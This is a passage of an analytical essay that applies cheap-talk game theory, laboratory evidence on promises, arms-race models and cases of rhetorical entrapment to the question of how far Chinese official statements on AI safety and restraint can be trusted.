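| Beijing's real judgement | Gain from the home audience | Gain from the foreign audience | Total |
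|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is serious | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Danger is minor | 3 | −2 | 1 |

If Beijing spoke only to foreigners, it would call the danger serious whether or not it was, and foreigners would learn nothing. A false alarm in public would avoid the loss of 2 abroad but give up the 3 at home, because needless controls would slow Chinese industry. Beijing therefore does better to tell the truth in public, so foreigners can believe a public statement that they should have ignored if Beijing had made it privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

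If the gain at home were only 1, the total in the lower row would be −1. Beijing would then raise a false alarm, and neither audience would learn anything from the public statement, although Chinese officials could have trusted the same words in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They mention summit meetings as a possible case, because leaders might say nothing of substance if all their negotiating statements were public. This is another reason, besides Katagiri and Min's finding that public statements are noisier, to pay attention to what Chinese officials say in closed meetings.

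Sometimes a speaker has reason to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions. Beijing might want Chinese companies to think AI is safe enough to adopt quickly, in line with its adoption targets, and foreigners to think it is dangerous enough that they should slow down. Neither audience could trust what it heard privately, but both might trust a public statement, because a lie that helped Beijing with one would hurt it with the other.

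Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, combined this idea with the Crawford and Sobel model. In their worked examples, a public speaker behaves as if addressing a single listener whose bias is the average of the two audiences' biases. If the biases are 0.5 in opposite directions, the average is 0, and the speaker can reveal the exact state in public but nothing in private. If one bias is 0 and the other 0.5, the average is 0.25 and public statements convey nothing, although the unbiased audience could have learned everything in private. With biases of 0 and 0.4, the average is 0.2 and the speaker can send two distinct public messages, so the biased audience learns a little that it couldn't have learned in private.

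Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play games of the Farrell and Gibbons kind for small sums of money. They made ten comparisons between two-audience games and the corresponding one-audience games. Senders' truthfulness changed or stayed the same as the theory predicted in all ten, and receivers' trust did so in eight. Receivers paid too much attention to their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other audience, although they improved with practice. Foreign readers of Chinese statements could easily make the same mistake. The students also told the truth and trusted each other more than the theory predicts, but they had much less at stake than governments do.

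A Chinese audience keeps Beijing honest only if people in China act on the published words. The party can tell ministries what it really wants in internal documents and closed meetings. If it does, officials need not rely on a speech in Shanghai, and a false alarm in that speech would do little harm at home. But many of the engineers and companies that use TC260's safety frameworks have little guidance beyond the published text. A false alarm in such a document could lead Chinese companies to spend money on the wrong tests. This supports Sheehan and Singer's view that texts for Chinese regulators and companies are better evidence of real thinking than texts for foreigners.

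A speaker with two audiences may also prefer to tell neither anything. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay as long as they think they have a chance. The boss wants to keep both, so reveals nothing. The double meaning of *anquan* could serve Beijing similarly, by letting Chinese companies keep building while foreign scientists feel reassured. In that case Beijing would be vague because it likes what both audiences already believe, and an outsider would learn nothing from the word.

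### Warnings in Chinese for Chinese readers

If a speaker might raise a false alarm because of foreigners, statements not aimed at them should be easier to trust. Such statements are relevant to a suspicion that Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, voiced at a congressional hearing in June 2025: that "there is no parallel conversation going on" in China about the risks of AI.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an online newsletter article, argues the opposite, drawing on the writings and speeches of three prominent scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted in English or in foreign media. Such statements would be a very poor way to persuade foreigners that China is careful.

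Some of the material is also old. In 2015 Huang, who later became president and then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain. Huang was hopeful but wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2022 Zhang, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen that "we have already lost control" although machines were still rudimentary.

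Experts who write for a Chinese audience have one less motive for insincerity, but others remain. Logogram thinks it plausible that some talk about safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Zhang may have a commercial motive, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Prominent people also sometimes repeat a message because the party has told them to, and they rarely contradict its guidelines. They have more freedom before the leadership has settled on a view, so an expert's early warning is better evidence of what the expert believes than one that follows a speech by Xi. Readers can also compare what experts say with what their institutions do. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Huang has called for as much investment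 in responding to risks as in development, but Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

The discussion also reaches well beyond a few scientists. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on superintelligent AI. Of these, 85% presented the essays neutrally, and coverage of each of the two most popular essays probably had more than a million readers. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it was a central theme of all four essays. One financial news outlet published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that called the Communist Party a threat. Cautious editors probably made these cuts, since state-affiliated bodies took little part in the coverage. The state's small role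 makes Mahnken's suspicion hard to sustain, but it also makes the coverage weak evidence of what the leadership thinks.

Official texts in Chinese can still be written with foreigners in mind. According to an expert commentary that accompanied the regulator's AI safety framework in 2025, examined by China Media Project, the framework would help China "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad. This weakens the case for treating the framework as purely domestic. It also shows why the Chinese texts are worth reading, because diplomats would be unlikely to stress that motive to the foreigners whose trust they wanted.

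Chinese authors also can't assume that foreigners won't read their work. AI Safety in China, an English-language newsletter, summarised a 2025 essay on national security that listed both the growing safety risks of AI and attempts by advanced countries to block latecomers. Officials know that foreigners translate such essays, so the argument from language is strongest for obscure or old material, like Huang's 2015 article.

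### Which equilibrium, what bias and whose language

A game with an equilibrium that uses three messages also has one that uses two, and a babbling equilibrium in which messages convey nothing. Jain and Roy assume that players use as many messages as they can, partly because both sides prefer that outcome. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second channel in which misreporting is costly, and used it to identify some equilibria as more reasonable than others. Governments often have such a channel, since a ministry that talks about danger can also pay for safety tests. Farrell and Rabin rely on common sense instead. They think it absurd for people with a common language and no reason to lie to treat each other's words as noise. This is persuasive for colleagues choosing a restaurant, one of their examples, but rival governments do have reasons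 to lie.

In the model, both sides also know the bias. An outsider doesn't know the size of Beijing's bias and may not know its direction. If Beijing expects American alarm to bring demands on China, it may want less restraint from Washington than Washington would choose, which makes b negative and reverses the pattern. With a bias of −0.05, the most alarming of the three messages covers only states above 0.87, so it would be strong evidence of serious concern. China's rejection of a slowdown makes this possibility worth taking seriously. A sentence like Xi's would then be stronger evidence than the same sentence from a government that hoped to slow its rival.

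Farrell and Rabin's argument depends on what they call a rich common language, in which listeners may doubt a message but can always understand it. On AI safety, Beijing and Washington only partly share such a language. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. When researchers for China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) asked its model about exchange programmes involving Uyghurs, it gave no information about any and replied with a stock statement that the government was working hard to preserve the traditional culture of every ethnic group. A Chinese regulator could count that answer as safe, but few foreign delegates at those meetings would use the word that way.

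## Talk between rivals who would both rather hold back

Xi's sentence about loss of control describes a danger. Governments can also announce what they will or won't do, as Xi did in November 2024 when he told Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Such announcements fall outside Crawford and Sobel's model, where only the listener acts. When both sides act, each wants to know what the other will do, and an announcement might help even if the two agree on all the facts.

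### When restraint depends on trust

Suppose China and the United States each decide whether to hold back their most advanced AI work or race ahead. The table gives invented payoffs, with China's listed first.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| China races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Rivals who would both rather hold back are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each side prefers joint restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If Beijing thinks the United States will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to China on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is two thirds or more, and the same is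 true for Washington. If each side puts the other's chance of restraint at 60%, both race and get 2, although both would prefer to hold back together and get 4. An announcement that raised both estimates to 70% would lead both to hold back.

If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any value of p. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Promises are empty in this game because Beijing would have no reason to keep a promise to hold back, and Washington would race even if it believed one.

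### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises are worth little even in an assurance game. In the first table, a China that means to race gets 3 if the United States holds back and only 2 if the United States races too. It would therefore promise restraint to persuade Washington to hold back, just as a China that means to hold back would. An agreement on joint restraint thus "conveys no information about what the players will do", in Aumann's words (quoted in Charness 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

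Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a believable promise might have. A promise is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to keep it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "We will hold back" has neither property. In the assurance game it is self-committing, since a China that expects American restraint does best to hold back too, but it isn't self-signalling, because a China bent on racing would say the same thing.

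The promise would be self-signalling if racing alone were worth less to China than racing together, say 1 instead of 3. A China that meant to race would then want the Americans to race as well, and would gain nothing by lying. It is hard to see why a country racing for AI would want its rival to race too, so Aumann's objection probably applies to most promises of restraint on AI.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk would still help considerably to bring about joint restraint. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if the speaker decides what to do before choosing what to say, but less so if the speaker talks first. A speaker who talks first may expect the listener to believe a promise to hold back, and keeping the promise is then the best choice.

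### Promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested this by paying students to play such games, usually for about ten rounds with changing partners. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross used a game in which the cooperative choice paid 1,000 points if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. The cautious choice paid 800 whatever the partner did. Cautious players therefore had no reason to mislead their partners, so this game doesn't fully test Aumann's objection.

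Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, ran the test with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Some played the same game as before. For the others, the cautious choice paid 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so a player who planned to be cautious gained by promising to cooperate. In the sessions with talk, both players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer and then chose freely.

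Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona and let only one player in each pair send a message, by marking a slip of paper. The payoffs again gave cautious players a reason to lie. In some sessions the sender had to choose an action before marking the slip. Other sessions used a prisoner's dilemma.

| Experiment | Who sent messages | Both cooperated, without talk | Both cooperated, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
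| Cooper and colleagues, no reason to lie | one player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, no reason to lie | both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to lie | both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to lie | both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, reason to lie, message before action | one player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, reason to lie, action before message | one player | 16% | 38% |
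| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | one player | not tested | 2% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both games, but when both had promised, both kept their word 93% of the time in the game without a reason to lie and 25% of the time in the game with one. In *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998), Vincent Crawford interprets such results as showing that talk works by reassuring players about each other, and that this reassurance is fragile.

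The Barcelona results support Farrell and Rabin. In one version of the game, which had the same two-thirds threshold as the assurance game above, a single free message raised joint cooperation from 21% to 84%. Honesty alone does not explain this increase, because in the prisoner's dilemma 79% of senders promised to cooperate and about nine in ten of them broke the promise.

Payoffs alone don't explain the gap between the two cities, because Charness also tried the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona and got 84% joint cooperation. Perhaps handwritten slips felt more binding than computer messages, or one message was easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, or the students in Barcelona expected more of each other. Players' expectations were about right in both places. With the Manchester payoffs, cooperating made sense only if the partner would cooperate at least seven times in eight. Manchester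 players cooperated about half the time after two promises, so distrust was sensible. Barcelona players who had promised cooperated about nine times in ten with the same payoffs, which was enough to justify trust. The same words and incentives can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on how people are used to treating promises.

The most useful finding for judging governments may be the effect of the order of events. When senders acted before they wrote, cooperation broke down in some groups but not in others, and by Charness's strictest test the results were no different from those without talk. A government that announces restraint after it has approved the data centres and training runs is in a similar position. However, states can check each other's past behaviour in ways that anonymous students could not.

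### How fear spreads, and how words can contain it

Players in the experiments knew each other's payoffs, but governments don't. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two countries that each know their own cost of arming but not the other's. The cost can be political or moral as well as financial. Most leaders in the model would rather that neither side armed, but a few would arm whatever the other side did.

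These few can be enough to make everyone arm. Suppose a leader's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. Arming alone brings an advantage worth 5, and failing to arm against an armed rival costs 125. Leaders with a cost below 5, who make up 5% of the total, will always arm. Everyone knows this, so each leader faces at least a 5% chance of an armed rival. That makes arming worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 11:

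0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 125 = 11

But now 11% of leaders will arm, and at an 11% risk arming is the better choice for anyone with a cost below about 18. The share keeps rising, to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, until everybody arms. Almost all these leaders wanted peace and were probably facing another leader who wanted it too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everybody arms whenever low-cost leaders are common enough, given the damage from being left behind. The condition is F(c) × d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of leaders with a cost below c and d is that damage.

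Now let both leaders send a free message, "Dove" or "Hawk", before deciding. The obvious arrangement would be for aggressive leaders to say Hawk and peaceful ones to say Dove. It fails, because admitting to aggression makes the rival arm, so aggressive leaders would pretend to be doves. Baliga and Sjöström found a stranger arrangement that works. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Leader | Cost of arming | Share of leaders | Message | Action |
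|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | below 19 | 19% | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 19 to 36 | 17% | Hawk | Holds back only if the rival also said Hawk |
| Normal | above 36 | 64% | Dove | Holds back only if the rival also said Dove |

Very tough leaders say Dove because they want to arm against an unarmed rival. Normal leaders say it because they want to avoid a race, and they accept some risk of being cheated. Fairly tough leaders say Hawk because they mainly want to match whatever the rival does, and saying Hawk guarantees that. If both leaders say Hawk, both hold back, since each has shown that it is not very tough and would otherwise have said Dove. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm.

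The arrangement works because the middle group does not say Dove. A leader who hears Dove knows there is a 23% chance that the rival is very tough, which makes arming worthwhile only for leaders whose cost of arming is below about 32. Any leader who says Dove and has a cost that low is very tough and would have armed anyway, so fear does not lead the others who said Dove to arm. In this example, neither side arms 44% of the time, one side arms alone 24% of the time, and both arm 32% of the time. Without talk, both always arm.

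Hearing Dove slightly raises the probability that the rival is very tough, which was 19% before anyone spoke. Normal and very tough leaders are equally certain to say Dove, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The message still helps because it rules out the leaders in between. A friendly statement may therefore have an effect even if an outsider is right that it doesn't distinguish a sincere government from the most dangerous kind.

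Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk can bring the chance of a race close to zero if determined armers are very rare. Even if the advantage of arming alone is 0.1 instead of 5, so that only one leader in a thousand would always arm, both sides hold back only 86% of the time. Peaceful leaders are still cheated sometimes, because determined armers gain by staying hidden and no arrangement of costless messages can make them reveal themselves.

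The two authors find examples of each kind of speaker in the history of arms control. In 1912 Britain tried friendly talks with Germany about battleships, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Germany responded as a hawk, and the race continued. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, a promise he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it.

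On this reading, a Chinese statement in favour of restraint would not reassure Washington that Beijing isn't a determined racer. China's dismissal of the American calls for a slowdown is a little more reassuring, because a determined racer would have said Dove. But this equilibrium depends on both sides understanding the messages in the same way, and a foreign ministry may sound tough to please people at home. The model also has other equilibria in which talk helps less, or not at all.

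In the model, fear spreads only when each side is unsure of the other. If both knew one side's preferences, the other would have much less reason to arm out of fear. Washington therefore has another option that doesn't depend on what Beijing says: American restraint that Chinese officials could check for themselves might ease some of the fear that Chinese promises cannot.

### Which game is the AI rivalry?

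All this assumes that most leaders prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Writers on AI disagree about whether they do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, classifies races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, because the dangers of racing make cooperation the better choice for a state that expects its rival to cooperate.

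*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same answer for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. In its final table, joint restraint is worth 5 to each side, and racing alone is worth 3 to the side that races. An earlier step valued joint restraint at 3, and the paper raised this to 5 on the ground that cooperation may also reduce the risk of military escalation. The conclusion depends heavily on that adjustment, because at 3 joint restraint would have been no better than racing alone.

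Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposing case. In the model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. Because each player would suffer the ruin whoever caused it, it cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and so deters neither, however large it is. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss, and that smaller disasters along the way would not slow them down.

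Both sides of this dispute can be right because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, racing by either country also carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount. There is no such risk if both hold back.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify holding back |
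|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of catastrophe | 1 | 2 | never enough |
| 5 | −1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 15 | −3 | 1.6 | 35% |

As Tan argues, tripling the harm from a catastrophe changes nothing if the rival is certain to race. But if the rival might hold back, increasing the harm turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and increasing it further reduces how much each side must trust the other in order to hold back.

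Tan acknowledges this difference. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cooperation can be stable when the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, but that model covers choices made before a race begins. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate. That seems reasonable for a final, irreversible decision to deploy, but less so for the years before it, when each side can still slow down, watch the other and speed up again. Talk is more useful in those earlier years. Tan's own remedies instead change the payoffs, by making developers liable for unsafe deployment or by sharing the winner's prize.

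Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map out when each game applies. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the rivals are and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possibilities:

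- Harmony: both states pause whatever the other does.
- Trust: each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game.
- Pre-emption: both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

Promises could make a difference mainly when the rivals trust each other. Rivals are most likely to pre-empt each other when they are nearly level, so talk may become less useful as China catches up. A pause is more feasible when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

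As Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the cost they perceive, so Xi's warnings are also useful as evidence of the cost China's leaders perceive. If those leaders really believe that AI could escape human control, they are more likely to see the rivalry as an assurance game, and a later promise of restraint from them would deserve more weight. But Beijing also complains of American "technological hegemony", which suggests that it thinks the winner's advantage is large, and that belief would favour pre-emption. Even a sincere fear of AI is therefore not enough to settle which game China's leaders think they are playing.

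A model from September 2026 lets the rivals adjust their speed continuously. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop AI. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

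- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because even joint racing pays better than joint restraint.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two cut-offs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between them. A firm slightly in the lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival that always races, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down is the better choice if the rival would respond by keeping to a safe pace too. The middle range is therefore an assurance game played over time, where an announcement of restraint could matter most. Faster safety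 research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. In the middle range, if even the worst hazard stays below the upper cut-off, firms can keep to a safe pace only if that delay is short enough, because a longer delay gives a cheat more time to build a lead before anyone reacts. At higher levels of danger, they can keep to a safe pace however long the delay. Unless both governments think the danger is that great, a promise to hold back will be worth more if the other side can soon tell whether it has been broken.

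## How a government can be held to its own words

Seeing that a rival has broken a promise helps only if the rival loses something by breaking it. In the models of racing, it loses the other side's restraint. A government can also lose standing with everyone else who heard the promise. Political scientists call it rhetorical entrapment when a government feels pressure to act on a principle it has stated publicly because others can shame it for inconsistency.

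### How entrapment works

Entrapment has four steps:

1. A government endorses a principle because doing so brings it some advantage, such as prestige or customers.
2. It later acts against the principle, and a critic points this out to people whose opinion the government values.
3. The government looks for a reply. It might say that the principle doesn't cover the case, that the critic is a hypocrite or that another principle matters more.
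4. If no reply satisfies those people, the government either changes its conduct or accepts the damage to its reputation.

The government need not have meant what it said at the first step. At the last step, it compares what it would lose by complying with the standing it would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If exposure would mean a loss of 10 and has a 40% chance of happening, even an insincere government will accept a loss of up to 4 to keep its word.

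Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms*, focus on the third step. They think it is hard to show that an argument has persuaded anyone, so they study rhetoric as a form of coercion. In their model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The claimant describes the issue and says that a policy follows, and the opponent can dispute the description or the policy. The opponent loses when it has no reply left that the public would accept, whatever it thinks privately. A critic of Beijing might say that people must stay in control of AI, and that China should therefore let outsiders test its most capable models. Xi has already accepted the first part, so Beijing could only dispute the second.

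Entrapment differs from domestic audience costs, which arise when voters or powerful people at home punish a leader for backing down from a public threat or promise. In entrapment the pressure can come entirely from abroad, so it can work on leaders who face no elections and on issues that voters ignore.

### Why the European Union let in its eastern neighbours

*The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) uses entrapment to explain why the European Union agreed to admit former communist countries. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France had reason to fear that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had little to bargain with, because the Union accounted for 40% to 65% of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for at most about 5% of its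 members' external trade. The first agreements, in December 1991, offered them closer trade without a promise of membership. Yet in June 1993 the members agreed that the associated countries "shall become members", and in March 1998 they opened negotiations with five of them.

Schimmelfennig traces the change to statements western leaders had made when they did not have to act on them. The Community's founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply, and its leaders regularly spoke of a united continent during the Cold War, when communist rule kept the eastern countries out. After 1989 the new eastern governments and their supporters took those words literally. Margaret Thatcher, whose government probably hoped that a larger Community would be a looser one, said the members couldn't call these countries part of Europe and then refuse to admit them. Jacques Delors, the president of the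 European Commission, mocked "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" from governments that blocked trade concessions on Monday.

The reluctant governments argued that new members would hold back integration among the old ones, but Germany and the Commission wanted both enlargement and closer integration. They could question Britain's motives more easily than Germany's. They could say that the applicants weren't ready, which was true but didn't justify refusing to promise eventual membership. Their own small concessions also made retreat harder. In 1991 France signed treaties supporting the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland, and Hungary's prime minister promptly declared "confidence in the French President's word".

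According to Schimmelfennig, the opponents of enlargement never changed their minds. They stopped objecting in public but kept bargaining hard over minor trade concessions. Their new statements were not sincere, but an outsider who believed them would still have correctly predicted what they would do.

Schimmelfennig admits having no direct evidence that fear for their credibility drove these governments. The main sign of entrapment is that opponents fell silent, but they might have had other reasons, such as expecting the costs to come much later. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) reconsidered the theory after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*. They found that it still held up well, but warned that populist competition and the weakening of the liberal order make it important to specify when the theory applies. The Union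 is also a favourable case for the theory, because its members form a close community and care about their reputation in it.

### Weapons bans and human rights

Campaigners have also used entrapment against governments' weapons policies. Britain at first resisted a complete ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It wanted to keep modern types that it believed left few unexploded bombs behind. Campaigners then produced evidence from Lebanon that one of these types failed far more often than its users claimed. In 2008 Britain gave up all its cluster munitions and signed the treaty banning them. The political scientist Margarita Petrova attributes Britain's change of policy to both entrapment and "normative enticement", in which a government is drawn towards a norm as well as shamed into it.

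But Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, notes that the United States, Russia and China opposed both this treaty and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. China has joined neither. American officials gradually made concessions on mines, and in 2014 the Obama administration said it would follow almost all of the ban. The Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020, so a government that has yielded to this kind of pressure can later reverse its position.

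The Soviet Union may be a closer precedent for China, since it was a great power under communist rule that endorsed language it had little wish to apply at home. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) recounts that Moscow wanted a European conference mainly to secure recognition of existing frontiers. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 gave it that recognition, but also committed the signatories to respect human rights. The Act endorsed non-intervention in other states' internal affairs as well, and LeBlanc's review of *The Helsinki Effect* (2002) recalls that most people expected this principle to prevail over human rights if the two conflicted.

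Eastern governments published the Helsinki Final Act at home, and citizens began to petition for the rights in it (Center for History and New Media). Soviet activists founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 to monitor their government's compliance, and the Charter 77 movement followed in Czechoslovakia. Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the Final Act gave opposition movements a common platform and contributed to the end of communist rule.

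The authorities arrested many of the monitors, and much of the criticism moved abroad. Helsinki Watch, an American group started with a $400,000 Ford Foundation grant, compiled reports from documents that activists sent out of the Soviet bloc. It tried to "shame and embarrass" repressive governments and lobbied diplomats at the Final Act's follow-up meetings. Its chair, Robert Bernstein, said that the persecution of the monitors had done the most to draw attention to Soviet abuses.

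All this took a long time. The Soviet authorities arrested Yuri Orlov, the head of the Moscow group, in 1977, and he was still in exile seven years later. In 1975, the Final Act would have been a poor guide to how Moscow would treat its critics over the next decade. Thomas's argument is about the longer run, when economic decline and changes in the Soviet leadership were also weakening communist rule, so the Final Act's own effect is hard to isolate.

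In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied a much larger group of 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each state's repression every year on a five-point scale, using US State Department and Amnesty International reports on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. They compared these scores with how many of the six main UN human rights treaties the state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations had members there. They allowed for wealth, trade, population, democracy and, in most versions of the analysis, past repression.

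States that had ratified more treaties were no less repressive. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's main analysis they were slightly more repressive, but this link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think governments often ratify for show, and that some use ratification as a shield against criticism. Their data can't distinguish this from repression that was getting worse anyway.

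States with more links to international organisations were less repressive in every version of the analysis. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the whole pattern a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign treaties they don't intend to keep and so help establish a standard that activists can use against them. But their count of links covers organisations of every kind, and a government that lets its citizens join many of them may already be more tolerant. Their *Justice Lost!* (2007) reports growing evidence that human rights laws work best in democracies or where civil society is strong, and may fail with the worst abusers.

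### Could critics hold Beijing to its words on AI?

These cases suggest that entrapment works best when the principle is specific, the government values its audience's opinion, critics can speak freely, and no competing principle gives the government an excuse. Chinese statements on AI differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| What Beijing has said | Could a critic show a breach? | Who would be likely to object? | Beijing's easiest reply |
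|---|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Rarely, because "control" has several meanings | Mostly foreign researchers and Western governments | Chinese AI is already under control |
| AI should not control nuclear weapons | Only with access to secret command systems | Almost any government | The accusation has no proof |
| AI needs laws, monitoring and emergency-response systems | Often, because outsiders can see whether China has published the rules | Chinese experts and foreign governments | The rules are coming, but must not hold back development |
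| China will share AI with poorer countries | Yes, if users lose access or help never arrives | Developing countries | Safety or security required the change |

The first statement is the weakest basis for entrapment. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's collection of comments on Xi's July speech that "control" can mean a preference for Chinese technology, as well as political control or technical safety. Beijing could satisfy that preference without making an AI system less likely to escape its operators. Xi's call for laws and emergency-response systems is more useful to a critic, who can ask a year later whether they exist.

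Beijing courts developing countries more openly than any other audience. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, describes the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as partly a way to get them to use Chinese AI. Their governments could embarrass Beijing, but they have more reason to complain about lost access than about a Chinese laboratory that skipped a test for loss of control.

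Holding Beijing to its promises could make it less cautious about AI. Schaefer mentions speculation that Chinese companies will soon stop releasing their models openly, partly because open release becomes more dangerous as models improve. In July, Xi renewed China's commitment to open-source AI. If Beijing later decided that a model was too dangerous to release, countries that had built their services on Chinese models could cite that commitment to oppose the decision.

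Foreign customers might help hold Beijing to its statements on AI safety. Beijing has reason to reassure them, and Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, argues in the same collection that this reason grows stronger as Chinese models catch up with American ones. If an accident showed those assurances to be false, Beijing would find customers who had relied on them harder to dismiss than officials in Washington.

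Critics inside China are much less free to criticise the government. Prominent Chinese scientists rarely contradict party guidelines, but they can criticise current practice while sounding loyal by quoting Xi when they ask for more safety research. Helsinki Watch overcame a similar obstacle with documents that activists sent abroad. Critics of Chinese AI sometimes don't need informants, because anyone can download and test an openly released model. They can't do this with military systems or with models that a company doesn't release.

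American critics can speak freely, but Beijing can easily question their motives, as opponents of enlargement could question Britain's. It has already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. A complaint from Brazil or Indonesia would be harder to dismiss, provided that the government making it could test Chinese models or trusted someone who had tested them.

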